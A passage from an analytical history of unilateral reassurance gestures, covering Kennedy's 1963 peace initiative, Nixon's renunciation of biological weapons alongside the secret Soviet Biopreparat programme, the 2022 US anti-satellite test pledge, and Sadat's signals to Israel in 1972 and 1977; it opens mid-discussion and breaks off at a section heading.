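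In June the Soviet delegate had rejected a Mexican draft treaty against nuclear weapons in orbit. On 19 September the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, reversed that position, and Kennedy agreed to talks the next day. The United Nations General Assembly endorsed the understanding by acclamation on 17 October. It was not a treaty, and Soviet radio, which had first reported an "agreement in principle", later described it only as an expression of intention. On 9 October, after a poor Soviet harvest, Kennedy approved the sale of surplus American wheat to the Soviet Union.

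Relations cooled from late October. The Soviet news agency TASS warned that NATO's plan for a jointly run nuclear force could block further agreements, and Kennedy's assassination on 22 November made them less likely. When the disarmament conference reopened in January 1964, Soviet negotiators rejected an American proposal to freeze the number of missiles and bombers.

Some reciprocal steps still continued. Khrushchev announced a cut in the military budget in December 1963, and in April 1964 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union simultaneously pledged to make less uranium and plutonium for weapons. Bunn also lists small troop pullbacks in Central Europe. The two sides talked informally before each step, but neither verified what the other did.

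### The moves and Osgood's rules

| Move | Where it followed Osgood | Where it departed |
|---|---|---|
| American test pledge, 10 June | Kennedy announced it as part of a new policy, and others could easily detect a breach | It depended on other states' restraint from the first day |
| Soviet publication of the speech and end of jamming, May and June | Moscow chose its own form of reply | Some of the jamming may have stopped before there was anything to reply to |
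| Soviet halt to bomber production, 15 June | It answered one kind of restraint with another | Outsiders could not check it at once |
| Hotline, 20 June | It carried little risk and opened a new field | The two sides negotiated it and had mostly settled it by April |
| Test ban treaty, 5 August | It went further than the pledge | The parties bargained over it, and it left underground tests alone |
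| Wheat sale, October | It extended the thaw to trade | The seller profited too |
| Understanding on weapons in orbit, 17 October | Each side stated its own intention, without a treaty | Nobody could easily see what a satellite carried |

Kennedy followed Osgood's rules on safety more closely than the others. He kept all his forces, promised to make no deal at the expense of allies, and reserved the right to resume testing if others did. He also announced his change of policy at the start, as Osgood advised, though he still called the Communist drive to impose a system on others the primary cause of world tension. He never had to follow the rule that the initiator should persist without a reply, because the Soviet press answered within days.

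The rule Kennedy followed least was that steps should grow as the rival returns them. In July Khrushchev proposed a freeze or cut in military budgets, fewer foreign troops in the two Germanies, measures against surprise attack, and the non-aggression pact. These were larger steps than a test ban, and Washington agreed to none of them that autumn. The Soviets departed from the rules too. Their negotiators often attacked the West in public while their government was reaching agreements in private. On 26 April, for example, a Soviet delegate made a blistering speech during discussion of the hotline. Clemens and Griffiths suspect that the hard line protected Khrushchev against Communists who might accuse him of colluding with imperialism. Osgood's plan relied on announcing concessions, but Khrushchev could safely make them only if he did not publicize them.

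### Whether Kennedy drew on Osgood

Bunn holds that the initiative drew on Osgood's ideas. He had earlier stated, in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), that Kennedy was familiar with Osgood's book, but he cited no evidence. Bidgood found copies listed in Kennedy's papers, but this does not settle whether Kennedy knew the book.

McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, gave the opposite account. Clinton St. Quarterly reported in 1987 that Bundy had not heard of GRIT until quite recently, and that Kennedy had no initiatives in mind beyond the speech. Bundy would probably have known about a planned series of concessions, though he could not know everything Kennedy had read and was looking back over more than twenty years.

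The writing of the speech points to other influences. Kennedy and his advisers discussed it for weeks in relative secrecy, according to the Wilson Center's *President Kennedy's Momentous Two Days*. American University's *No Problem of Human Destiny is Beyond Human Beings* credits the magazine editor and peace campaigner Norman Cousins with secretly writing it, but the journalist I. F. Stone, in a 1970 article for The New York Review of Books, names Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen as the drafter. According to Sorensen's memoir, which Stone quotes, Kennedy particularly valued a letter in which Cousins suggested that a peaceful posture might at least make new Soviet attacks on American policy sound hollow, even if it failed to prevent them. Osgood would have disliked that reasoning, because he required sincerity. On this evidence, Kennedy made an opening move that Osgood might have designed,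 but without Osgood's plan for what should come next.

### Etzioni's experiment in psychological disarmament

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni gave the episode its usual name in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967). He read it as an experiment in psychological disarmament, in which gestures that gave up little military strength lowered tension and so made agreements possible. His evidence was that the Soviet Union answered the American initiatives and then offered its own, and that the dangers critics had warned of did not appear.

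According to Etzioni, as quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly, the experiment ended because the administration thought Western hopes for further measures were running too high. West Germany was objecting more and more bitterly, and an election year was near. Each new Soviet offer forced Washington either to respond or to let the new spirit weaken, and Washington risked losing control of the process. On this account, the experiment stopped because it was working, not because the Soviet Union had exploited it. Bunn objects that Etzioni missed the steps that continued under Lyndon Johnson, which would make the ending less abrupt than Etzioni thought.

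One summer without a comparison case cannot prove much, and several of the supposed replies began before the speech. That leaves Khrushchev's praise, the bomber halt, the reversal on weapons in orbit and a change in Soviet propaganda. The change in propaganda may be the best evidence for Etzioni. Clemens and Griffiths find that Soviet propaganda was hostile from March to May and much milder from 15 June to October, when it began to blame "militarist" groups in the West for obstruction instead of stressing the American government's aggressiveness. Progress in private talks does not easily explain the change, because the propaganda stayed hostile in April and May while the same talks were moving forward.

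### Cuba, China and the talks already under way

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave both leaders a strong reason to seek agreement. Roger Hilsman, an official in Kennedy's State Department, argued in a memoir that the same pressures explained both Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba and the later thaw. Khrushchev faced an unfavourable strategic balance, a quarrel with China and more demands on his budget than he could meet, and all of these remained after he withdrew the missiles. Yet Clemens and Griffiths find no immediate or dramatic change in the Soviet position after the crisis. Khrushchev's offer that December of two or three inspections a year only returned to what he had accepted in 1960. The crisis helps to explain why the two sides wanted an agreement in 1963, but not why they reached it in July.

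American University argues that the Cuban missile crisis and six years of talks had not been enough to bring a treaty until the speech "unlocked" the door. The order of events counts against this. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to Khrushchev on 24 April and 31 May, and his second reply cleared the way for the Moscow meeting that Kennedy announced in the speech. The West had already proposed a ban limited to the treaty's three environments in August 1962, and the Soviet Union had accepted within days on condition of a moratorium on underground tests. At most, then, the speech helped Khrushchev to drop that condition. Clemens and Griffiths think he may have decided to drop it before he announced the change on 2 July. On 7 June, three days before the speech, a Soviet magazine drew attention to the American secretary of state's support for a partial ban.

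China gave Khrushchev a further motive. Talks between the Soviet and Chinese parties opened in Moscow on 5 July and overlapped with the test ban negotiations. Stone argues that a non-aggression pact with NATO would have protected the Soviet Union's western side if it fought China. Wang (2020) notes that the treaty worsened relations between Moscow and Peking. That could make Khrushchev's acceptance of the treaty a costly signal, because a Soviet government planning to attack the West would have wanted to keep its largest ally, but he gave up little if he already thought the alliance could not be saved.

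Wenger and Suri (2000), in *The Nuclear Revolution, Social Dissent, and the Evolution of Détente*, warn against explaining the thaw only by the superpowers' fear of each other's weapons. They also point to pressure for reform, within both alliances and at home, that leaders in East and West shared. Together, these causes leave the speech a modest role. It probably made it easier for Khrushchev to defend an agreement that was already within reach.

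### What the moves cost

Stone called the treaty a theatre of delusion. His evidence came mainly from the Senate hearings of August 1963, in which Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, explained how little the United States would give up. The United States had more than 500 missiles and planned to have over 1,700 by 1966. A London institute estimated that the Soviet Union had about 75 intercontinental missiles early in 1963. McNamara argued that limiting the Soviets to underground tests, with which Americans had more experience, would "prolong the duration of our technological superiority".

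The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, supported the treaty only in return for four safeguards. Kennedy promised them an aggressive programme of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories, better monitoring of other countries, and readiness to resume atmospheric testing if national security seemed to require it, even without a Soviet breach. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

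The Atomic Energy Commission told Stone that it had announced 210 American tests between the treaty and April 1970, or more than 30 a year. Stone compared this with the commission's figure of 98 for the years before the treaty to show that testing had more than doubled, but the earlier figure must be wrong, since the government later listed over 200 tests in the atmosphere alone. His main point still holds, because underground testing let the United States develop missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads, and the competition became more intense.

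Kennedy's pledge and signature were weak as costly signals, because an American government that wanted to keep its lead and perhaps exploit it would have signed the same treaty, for the reasons McNamara gave. In Kydd's terms, the first-round stakes were so low that benign and hostile actors would have behaved alike. Khrushchev's signature was more informative. He had insisted for years on a ban that covered underground tests, but he accepted one that favoured the United States, which meets Yoder's condition for a reassuring agreement. Washington could still explain his concession as weakness, as Dulles had explained earlier Soviet concessions.

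The first steps may still have made larger ones possible, as Osgood hoped. Bunn believes they did, and that the changed atmosphere paved the way for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and then for talks on strategic arms. Stone replies that the strategic arms talks could have begun in 1963 but began about seven years later, after another round of arms building. He also believes that Khrushchev's failure to win anything concrete from Kennedy helped bring him down in October 1964. That is conjecture, and Khrushchev's colleagues had other complaints, including his retreat over Cuba and the state of Soviet farming.

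## Renouncing a weapon first: biological weapons in 1969 and anti-satellite tests in 2022

Kennedy's 1963 test pledge did not eliminate any American weapons. In 1969 Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, and the United States destroyed its stocks without asking for anything in return. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning these weapons but secretly built the largest biological weapons programme any country has ever had. In 2022 the United States again went first, pledging to stop destructive anti-satellite missile tests. No country is known to have carried out such a test in the next three years.

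### Nixon's decision

The United States had run a biological weapons programme since 1943. Scientists at Fort Detrick in Maryland developed the agents, a plant at Pine Bluff in Arkansas produced them, and the military tested live germs over the Pacific. In 1969 Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, asked for an immediate review of chemical and biological weapons, according to the U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, then recommended a study of the whole policy.

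The case for giving up germ weapons was largely military. They took days to work, depended on the weather and might spread to the attacker's own troops. The United States could answer any attack with nuclear weapons. If it treated germ weapons as normal, it would encourage poorer countries to make them, and some that could not build nuclear weapons might succeed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option anyway. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire later recalled the president asking what use germs were as a deterrent when he would never use them and could reply with nuclear weapons.

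The Nixon administration also faced public anger. In March 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an army test range in Utah after a nerve gas trial, and critics were attacking the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced "any form of deadly biological weapons that either kill or incapacitate", and in February 1970 he added toxins, the poisons that living things produce. He kept research on defence, and Kissinger ordered an annual review of it in *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*. In November Nixon also decided to back a British draft treaty and to ask the Senate to approve the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 ban on using poison gas and germs in war.

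Zilinskas (2016) reports in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that American and foreign reporters watched the army dispose of its agents and munitions. The army also began handing buildings at Fort Detrick to cancer researchers, and Washington invited Soviet officials to visit. This was close to an ideal opening move by Osgood's standards, because Nixon announced the step, carried it out whether or not Moscow replied, and kept the nuclear forces that made it safe.

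### A treaty without inspectors

The Soviet Union opposed the British idea of a separate treaty on biological weapons until 1971. Its change of position looked at the time like a reply to Nixon. The two superpowers then settled the final text between them. According to University of Maryland slides (2013) on the history of the Soviet programme, the two countries removed a ban on research and the verification provisions, although other historians doubt that the British draft ever provided for on-site inspections.

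Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. It bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. A laboratory may grow anthrax to make a vaccine but not to fill a bomb, so an outsider has to judge what the anthrax is for. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. When the Soviet Union ratified the convention in 1975, it declared that it had no biological weapons.

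### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since about 1928, but by the late 1960s the programme was producing so little that, according to one of its scientists, commanders considered closing it. It was saved by Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge, who believed in the weapons, and Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. Ovchinnikov saw that Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West and that only the military had the money to help it catch up. He reportedly said that nobody in the party leadership would pay for ten new drugs, but that one weapon would win full support.

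According to a scientist who later defected, Ovchinnikov sent the Soviet leadership a memorandum in 1970 or early 1971 arguing that the country should use the new techniques of genetic engineering to make weapons. The Central Committee approved a huge expansion at the end of 1971, according to the University of Maryland. Zilinskas writes that a secret order the same year set up Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation that would do much of the work. The Soviet Union was therefore committing itself to the new programme a few months before it signed the convention.

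Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's first deputy chief, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) that it had more than forty sites. By 1987 it could have produced 200 kilograms of dried anthrax or plague bacteria a week if ordered to, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Its scientists tried to make plague and anthrax that antibiotics could not treat, and to hide a virus inside a bacterium so that the drug that killed the bacterium would release the virus. The weapons the military stockpiled all came from older, unmodified strains, and the engineered ones were not ready until around 1990.

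The Soviet program stayed secret for almost two decades. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. When American diplomats asked about the outbreak, the officials accused them of harming the convention and destroying détente, the easing of relations between the superpowers. Then in October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain.

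According to documents described in History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010), the American and British governments protested privately in May 1990, and Soviet leaders debated how far to keep up the cover-up before choosing a written denial. When Alibek delivered it to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, Karpov said he knew "that none of what is written here is true". Mikhail Gorbachev also denied the programme.

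Russia's first president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the Soviet biological weapons programme in April 1992 and ordered it closed. That September, in a joint statement with the United States and Britain, Russia formally admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the convention. But the Russian government later took the position that no offensive programme ever existed, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

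### What Moscow believed

One explanation is that Soviet officials didn't believe Nixon. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured the former American weapons buildings with three colleagues. The conversion to cancer research had barely begun, and he complained that the visit was superficial. Scientists from the secret Soviet laboratories all told Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, the historians of the programme, that the KGB had briefed them that the Americans were still making germ weapons. Officials also argued that Washington had shut the government laboratories and moved the work to universities and drug companies.

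This suspicion had some basis. Leitenberg testified that the American programme had itself tried before 1969 to breed antibiotic-resistant strains (*The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, U.S. House of Representatives, 2014). In 1970 an American army journal led with an article on "ethnic weapons", germs or chemicals that would harm some races more than others. An article like that in a Soviet military journal would almost always have had official approval, and Soviet readers probably assumed the same of the American one.

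The other explanation is that the Soviet officials who mattered knew Nixon was telling the truth and saw an opportunity, as a hostile government can when it believes a rival has given up a weapon. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the United States had ended its programme. Military intelligence often exaggerated American strength to the General Staff, which used the figures to win money for its projects, and an honest report would have hurt Smirnov's case.

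It is unclear which explanation matters more, because the Soviet decision papers are still secret. Each may be true of different people, since a bench scientist in Siberia had no way to check a KGB briefing, while the officials who wrote it may have known better. Moscow's suspicion began before Nixon's speech. Zilinskas cites the intelligence analyst Raymond Garthoff, who traced a top-secret Soviet decree of August 1967. It reviewed what Moscow took to be a successful American chemical and biological programme and ordered preparations to match it. Garthoff found only an index entry for the decree, because the files were closed.

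### The American deception

American agencies had meanwhile been trying to make Moscow believe in a secret programme. In the 1960s, in an operation called Shocker, the FBI and the army fed Soviet intelligence false documents on chemical weapons, along with some papers on botulinum toxin. They also used Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who had become an American agent, to mislead Moscow about which germs the Americans were working on. After November 1969, according to the University of Maryland, Moscow heard instead that the United States was keeping a hidden offensive programme despite Nixon's announcement.

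So one part of the American government was undoing another's signal. The operation ended in mid-1971, after the FBI described it to a group of State Department officials and one of them alerted the National Security Council.

Garthoff told the story in *Polyakov's Run* (2000), published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In its summary of the article, the magazine asked whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever". Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the deception "a horrendous mistake" and say it may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped.

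The FBI's false reports may have contributed to the expansion of the Soviet program, since they arrived while Ovchinnikov was making his case and stopped a few months before the Central Committee acted. But none of the Politburo papers that have come to light mentions them, nor does any account of the 1971 decision, and no former Soviet scientist whom the historians interviewed had heard of them. Ovchinnikov's ambitions and Smirnov's convictions would explain the expansion even without the reports.

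Even so, such a report could do great damage. Suppose a Soviet analyst has followed the destruction of the American stocks and puts the chance that the programme is over at 60%. An agent he trusts then tells him it continues. If he thinks such a report is six times as likely when the programme continues as when it has ended, he should cut his estimate to 20%. Because the stocks were never what worried him, one convincing lie outweighs their public destruction.

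### Looking inside a laboratory

Nixon could have sent a better signal by opening more facilities to visitors, but it is hard to say how many would have been enough. A suspicious visitor to Fort Detrick could always suppose that the real work had moved to a university, and no American president could have opened every university and drug company to Soviet inspectors.

The Soviet program shows how little inspectors might find on a visit. About 15% of Biopreparat's work was civilian, partly to explain the buildings to local people. At Vector, its virus institute in Siberia, about 30 of 4,200 staff were cleared to know that the work was offensive. An inspector who questioned 50 employees at random would have had about a 30% chance of meeting at least one of them, and that person would still have had to tell the truth. American and British visitors confirmed their suspicions when they toured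 Biopreparat sites in the early 1990s, but by then defectors had told them where to look.

Those visits broke down as well. The agreement had given Russia the right to visit American sites in return. Russian negotiators insisted on settling definitions and rules before anyone entered their military laboratories, and asked for access to American military medical laboratories abroad. The process had collapsed by 1996. Governments began negotiating an inspection system for the convention itself in 1995, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspections would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of honest laboratories and companies. That is a fair description of the difficulty, but the treaty still had no inspection system, as in 1972.

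### The pledge of April 2022

An anti-satellite test is much harder to hide. In a destructive direct-ascent test, a missile launched from the ground, a ship or an aircraft hits a satellite without entering orbit itself. The fragments stay in orbit, travelling at more than seven kilometres a second, and ground radars can track the larger ones.

Four countries have done this. The table shows one test by each.

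| Country | Date | Approximate height of target | Debris |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | January 2007 | 860 km | More than 3,000 trackable pieces, many of which will stay in orbit for decades |
| United States | February 2008 | 250 km | Nearly all gone within months |
| India | March 2019 | 280 km | Most gone within months |
| Russia | November 2021 | 480 km | More than 1,500 trackable pieces |

After the Russian test, the seven people on the International Space Station, two of them Russian, took shelter in their capsules in case they had to leave.

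On 18 April 2022, Vice President Kamala Harris announced at Vandenberg Space Force Base in California that the United States would not conduct destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile tests. She called on other countries to promise the same. Canada was the first, in May, and Japan, Germany, Britain, South Korea, Australia and France followed within the year. By late 2023, 37 countries had made the commitment, including every member of the European Union.

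On 7 December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted by 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to call on all states to commit not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles. Russia and China voted against, and India abstained. Neither the resolution nor the national pledges are legally binding.

Russia and China objected that the United States was giving up tests it no longer needed. The pledge did not stop it from developing, building or deploying anti-satellite missiles, and it did not cover other ways of attacking satellites. Both governments prefer a treaty they first proposed in 2008, which would ban placing weapons in space and using force against objects there. Washington has long replied that the draft has no means of verification and would allow the ground-based missiles that Russia and China have. Each side wants to start with limits that would restrict the other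 more.

Neither Russia nor China has promised to stop destructive anti-satellite tests, but neither is known to have destroyed a satellite with a missile in the three years after the American pledge. This is weak evidence that the pledge restrained them, because China had not done so since 2007, when foreign criticism was severe, and both countries have their own satellites and crews to protect.

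### What a quiet sky proves

The American promise of 2022 is easier to believe than Nixon's because other countries would detect a breach. China did not acknowledge its 2007 test for nearly two weeks, but American radars found the debris within days, and the news was public before China confirmed it. Private companies have since built tracking radars too, so governments without their own can check compliance without relying on the United States.

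Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a country is keeping a promise. If a breach would be detected 95% of the time and none has been, the observer can raise that estimate to 95%. If a breach would be detected only 10% of the time, as might be true of a well-disguised laboratory, finding none raises the estimate only to 53%. Two equally honest governments could therefore keep their promises for the same length of time and be trusted to very different degrees.

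But the absence of new debris shows only that nobody has destroyed a satellite. A country can practise by aiming to miss, or by firing much the same interceptor at a ballistic missile in flight. The American pledge does not cover such tests, and debris tracking would not reveal them. Other weapons are even harder to detect. In February 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a satellite meant to carry a nuclear weapon, which could disable many other satellites at once. President Putin denied any plan to put nuclear weapons in space. In April Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution, drafted by the United States and Japan, that reaffirmed the existing ban on putting them there. Checking from the ground whether a satellite carries a nuclear weapon is as hard as it was in 1963, when governments reached their understanding on weapons in orbit.

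### Were they cheap?

Critics can say that the United States gave up something it did not want in both cases, though this is partly unfair for 1969. According to *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history by Ed Regis, Nixon ended the programme just when it "had finally reached fruition" after 25 years. The weapons worked, but they added little to what nuclear weapons already did, so an American government with aggressive plans could have given them up almost as readily as a peaceful one. By Kydd's standard, the renunciation was therefore weak evidence about American intentions, even if Moscow had fully believed it.

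The American decision might have influenced Moscow in another way. Some Soviet officers already thought germ weapons pointless now that their country had so many nuclear ones, and Zilinskas suggests that the decision may have strengthened their hand. When a state gives up a weapon as useless, its rival has a reason to do the same that does not depend on trust. Smirnov could counter this argument only by persuading his colleagues that the Americans were secretly continuing, so he would have very much welcomed the false reports if they reached him.

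The charge fits the 2022 pledge better. The United States had destroyed satellites with missiles in 1985 and 2008, so it knew that it could. It also depended on satellites more than any other country and had the most to lose from debris. Of the 37 countries that had made the pledge by late 2023, it was the only one that had ever carried out such a test. Most of the others had no missile to test, so they gave up nothing by making the pledge.

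Because the United States gave up little in either case, it could also safely act alone. If Russia tests again while the United States refrains, Washington loses little because it already has a missile that works, so it can refrain without much trust in Russia. A promise to give up more would be more reassuring. The United States could offer to give up the interceptors themselves, but the navy's version, which it used in 2008, also defends against ballistic missiles, and Washington has shown no sign of wanting to part with it.

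## Egypt's signals to Israel, 1972 and 1977

Anwar Sadat became president of Egypt in 1970 and wanted to recover the Sinai peninsula, which Israel had captured in the 1967 war. In 1972 and again in 1977, he took a large public step without first securing anything in return. In July 1972 he sent home thousands of Soviet soldiers, but neither the United States nor Israel made him an offer. In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel by surprise. In November 1977 Sadat flew to Jerusalem to address Israel's parliament, the Knesset, and nearly all Israelis polled days later said that Egypt wanted peace.

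### The Soviet departure

After 1967 the Soviet Union rebuilt Egypt's army and sent pilots, missile crews and advisers, more than 15,000 people at the peak. In May 1971 Sadat told the American secretary of state, William Rogers, that Egypt had to pay for them in hard currency it could not afford. He promised that the ground troops would leave within six months if Israel agreed to an interim settlement on the Suez Canal. Rogers replied that once most of them had gone it would be "a different ballgame". *The Russians Are Going* (Daigle, 2004) reconstructs the conversation from Nixon's Oval Office tapes.

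The settlement failed that summer. An American envoy hinted to Golda Meir, Israel's prime minister, that Sadat wanted to reduce the Soviet presence in Egypt, but admitted that he could not tell whether Sadat meant it. Meir was sceptical, because Egypt had just signed a friendship treaty with Moscow and was expecting a visit from the Soviet defence minister.

In mid-July 1972 Sadat ended the Soviet military mission in Egypt. He meant this mainly as a signal to Washington, which he thought could make Israel withdraw. Five weeks later, CIA analysts judged in *The Russian Ouster* (1972) that Sadat hoped the United States would respond by pressing Israel, though he expected little before the November election. They also listed motives unrelated to reassurance, including Egyptian officers' anger at Soviet conduct.

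### Why nobody answered

Rogers, who had received Sadat's promise, signed the order not to react when Sadat kept it. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Interests Section in Egypt* told the American diplomat in Cairo not to show even curiosity. Henry Kissinger assured the Soviet ambassador that the United States would not "play little games" in Egypt. Nixon had met the Soviet leaders in Moscow in May and did not want to endanger détente by seeming to profit from their embarrassment.

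Sadat also made the step hard to interpret. Osgood recommended announcing such a step as part of a policy of reducing tension and inviting a reply. Instead, Sadat gave a four-hour speech on 24 July in which he refused to steer Egypt towards the United States. Israeli officials called the speech "war-like" and saw no new Egyptian policy, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Sadat's 'war-like' Speech for Home Consumption, Israelis Say* (1972).

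Israel did make some response. Meir invited Sadat on 26 July to "meet as equals", and JTA's *No Response from Egypt to Recent Conciliatory Israeli Statements* cites sources who counted two more friendly statements by Israeli ministers. But Meir was repeating a demand for direct talks that Egypt had long refused. The CIA analysts saw why she might feel no need to offer more. Israelis thought their country stronger than ever, American weapons were arriving, and the Soviet units had gone, so Sadat could no longer trade their removal for concessions.

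The step was also weak evidence of whether Egypt would attack, the question that mattered most to Israel. Egypt would have sent the Soviet forces home if it wanted American mediation, but it might also have done so if it wanted to fight and Moscow was holding it back. Daigle rejects the second explanation and argues that Sadat wanted to avoid a war he would lose. Sadat's own account, in *Al-Sadat ends the services of all Soviet military experts* on yom-kippur-1973.info, fits this argument less neatly. He recalls planning to be ready for military action by November 1972 if every avenue to peace stayed blocked.

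CIA analysts concluded that war had become less likely and that Egypt could not hold ground across the Suez Canal for more than about a day. Fourteen months later, Egyptian troops crossed the canal and held their ground. The forecast had given Washington a reason to relax instead of negotiate.

Some historians doubt that Sadat expelled the Soviets. Ginor and Remez, in *Sadat didn't expel Soviet "advisors"*, argue that Moscow withdrew combat units voluntarily and that these were not mainly advisers. But on 18 July a Soviet diplomat told the Yugoslav Embassy in Cairo (1972) that all the Soviet experts had stopped work the day before and would leave as soon as possible, which better fits the usual account of an expulsion. If Ginor and Remez are right, Sadat gave up less by the gesture than he seemed to.

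### The flight to Jerusalem

In September 1977 Moshe Dayan, Israel's foreign minister, secretly met an Egyptian deputy prime minister in Morocco. According to summaries in the Israel State Archives' *No More War* (2017), the Egyptian said that Sadat would meet Israel's new prime minister, Menachem Begin, only after Begin accepted the principle of leaving the occupied territories. On 9 November Sadat told the Egyptian parliament that he would go even to the Knesset for peace. Although Begin offered negotiations without preconditions, which was less than Sadat had demanded in September, Sadat landed in Israel on 19 November.

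Sadat's foreign minister, Ismail Fahmy, resigned in protest. Sadat had broken the Arab refusal to recognise Israel without consulting other Arab governments. *The Reaction in Israel to the Sadat Initiative* (Shoufani, 1978) quotes the Israeli editor Uri Avnery, who wrote that Sadat had endangered his life and his regime, while Begin had not paid "even a piastre with a hole in it". Egyptians acclaimed Sadat, so the danger at home at first looked smaller than expected. The danger abroad was greater, and the Arab League suspended Egypt in 1979. In October 1981 Islamist soldiers assassinated Sadat, and the peace was one of their several grievances.

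These losses would have hurt an Egyptian leader planning another war more than one who wanted peace. To fight again, Egypt would have needed Syria to open a second front, as it had in 1973, and Arab money to pay for the war. Sadat had taken an earlier step of the same kind when he reopened the Suez Canal and a million Egyptians went back to live beside it. Ezer Weizman, Israel's defence minister, told his generals that someone who had done this "won't run back into a war so fast".

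Sadat had also limited his own choices. The political scientists Zeev Maoz and Dan Felsenthal analysed such self-binding commitments in 1987. *2 x 2 Games of Commitment in World Politics* (1989), which extends their work, finds that only one side gains by binding itself in each of their three games. That side commits to a dominated strategy, one that leaves it worse off than the alternative whatever the rival does, and the rival benefits too. The payoffs below are invented to show how this could apply to Sinai, and they assume that Israel values a secure peace above the land.

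| | Israel returns Sinai | Israel keeps Sinai |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt gives up the option of war | Egypt 3, Israel 4 | Egypt 1, Israel 3 |
| Egypt keeps the option of war | Egypt 4, Israel 1 | Egypt 2, Israel 2 |

Egypt does better by keeping the option of war whether Israel keeps Sinai or returns it. Israel expects this and keeps Sinai, so each side gets a payoff of 2. If Egypt can first give up the option in a way that Israel believes, Israel does best to return the land, and the payoffs rise to 3 and 4. This can work even if Israel distrusts Egypt's intentions, because the commitment limits what Egypt can do. Sadat's 1977 visit to Jerusalem tied his hands and sank some costs, but it bound him only in part because he still had an army.

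### The chief of staff's warning

Mordechai Gur, the Israeli chief of staff, suggested in a newspaper interview on 15 November that the visit might be a cover for war preparations. Weizman reprimanded him. Some defence officials feared a trick until the door of Sadat's aircraft opened.

The generals met on 22 November, the day after Sadat left. All of them had fought in the war he began by surprise four years earlier. According to the minutes in Ynet's *Hours after Sadat visit, IDF generals questioned Egypt's intentions*, Gur reported that after the Knesset speeches the Defence Ministry and several ministers had told him to prepare the war reserve stores. One general complained that Sadat had spoken of ending the state of war but not of peace. The head of military intelligence thought Sadat was sincere, though The Jerusalem Post's *Defense Ministry reveals new details on Sadat’s historic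 visit to Israel* reports that he too had wondered about deception.

Their doubts were reasonable. Suppose an Israeli minister put the chance that Egypt was benign at 20%. If a benign president had a 10% chance of making the trip and a hostile one had a 1% chance, the visit should have raised the minister's trust to 71%. Gur feared that a hostile president could gain something by coming, such as surprise. If that made the hostile president's chance of coming 4%, the minister's trust should have risen only to 38%, too little to justify restraint under the payoffs used earlier. A chief of staff also has more to lose from missing an attack than from missing a chance of peace.

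The cabinet met two days after the generals did. Begin, Dayan, Weizman and the deputy prime minister, who had all talked with the Egyptians, reported that Egypt genuinely wanted an agreement.

### What Israelis believed

In the summer of 1975, 79% of Israelis expected Egypt to attack within five years of any new agreement, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Israelis' views of Arab aims*. Four in five thought the Arabs' long-term goal was to exterminate them. No pollster seems to have repeated those questions after Sadat's visit, but Peled's *Public Opinion in Israel* reports regular surveys of Jewish adults in the larger cities from October 1977 to June 1979.

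| Share who agreed | Before the visit | Just after it | Between Camp David and the treaty | Mid-1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt wants peace | — | 94% | 50% | 73% |
| Israel's situation is good or very good | 22% | 55% | 13% | 27% |
| The government is handling the general situation well | 55% | 81% | 44% | 41% |

Sadat called the conflict 70% psychological on one occasion and 90% on another. Berenji (2020), in *Sadat and the Road to Jerusalem*, finds in declassified documents that Sadat hoped to address Israel's fears directly, so that its leaders would feel safe enough to trade land for peace. The social psychologist Herbert Kelman, who took up Sadat's phrase "psychological barrier" in a 1985 article, emphasised each side's fear that the other denied its right to exist as a nation. This fear helps to explain why a visit could reassure Israel when an offer on borders could not, since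 returning land to a rival that wants your destruction brings it closer to you. Sadat told the Knesset that Egypt would welcome Israelis "among us, with full security and safety", and his presence in Jerusalem already implied recognition.

The figures also show how quickly such trust can fade. Egypt did not move towards war between the visit and the winter of 1978–79, yet belief in its wish for peace fell by almost half. Peled attributes the lost optimism to difficult negotiations and to the contrast with the visit, which nothing could match. Some Israelis took Egypt's hard bargaining as a reason to doubt Sadat, although a sincere government can also bargain hard.

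### Begin's reply

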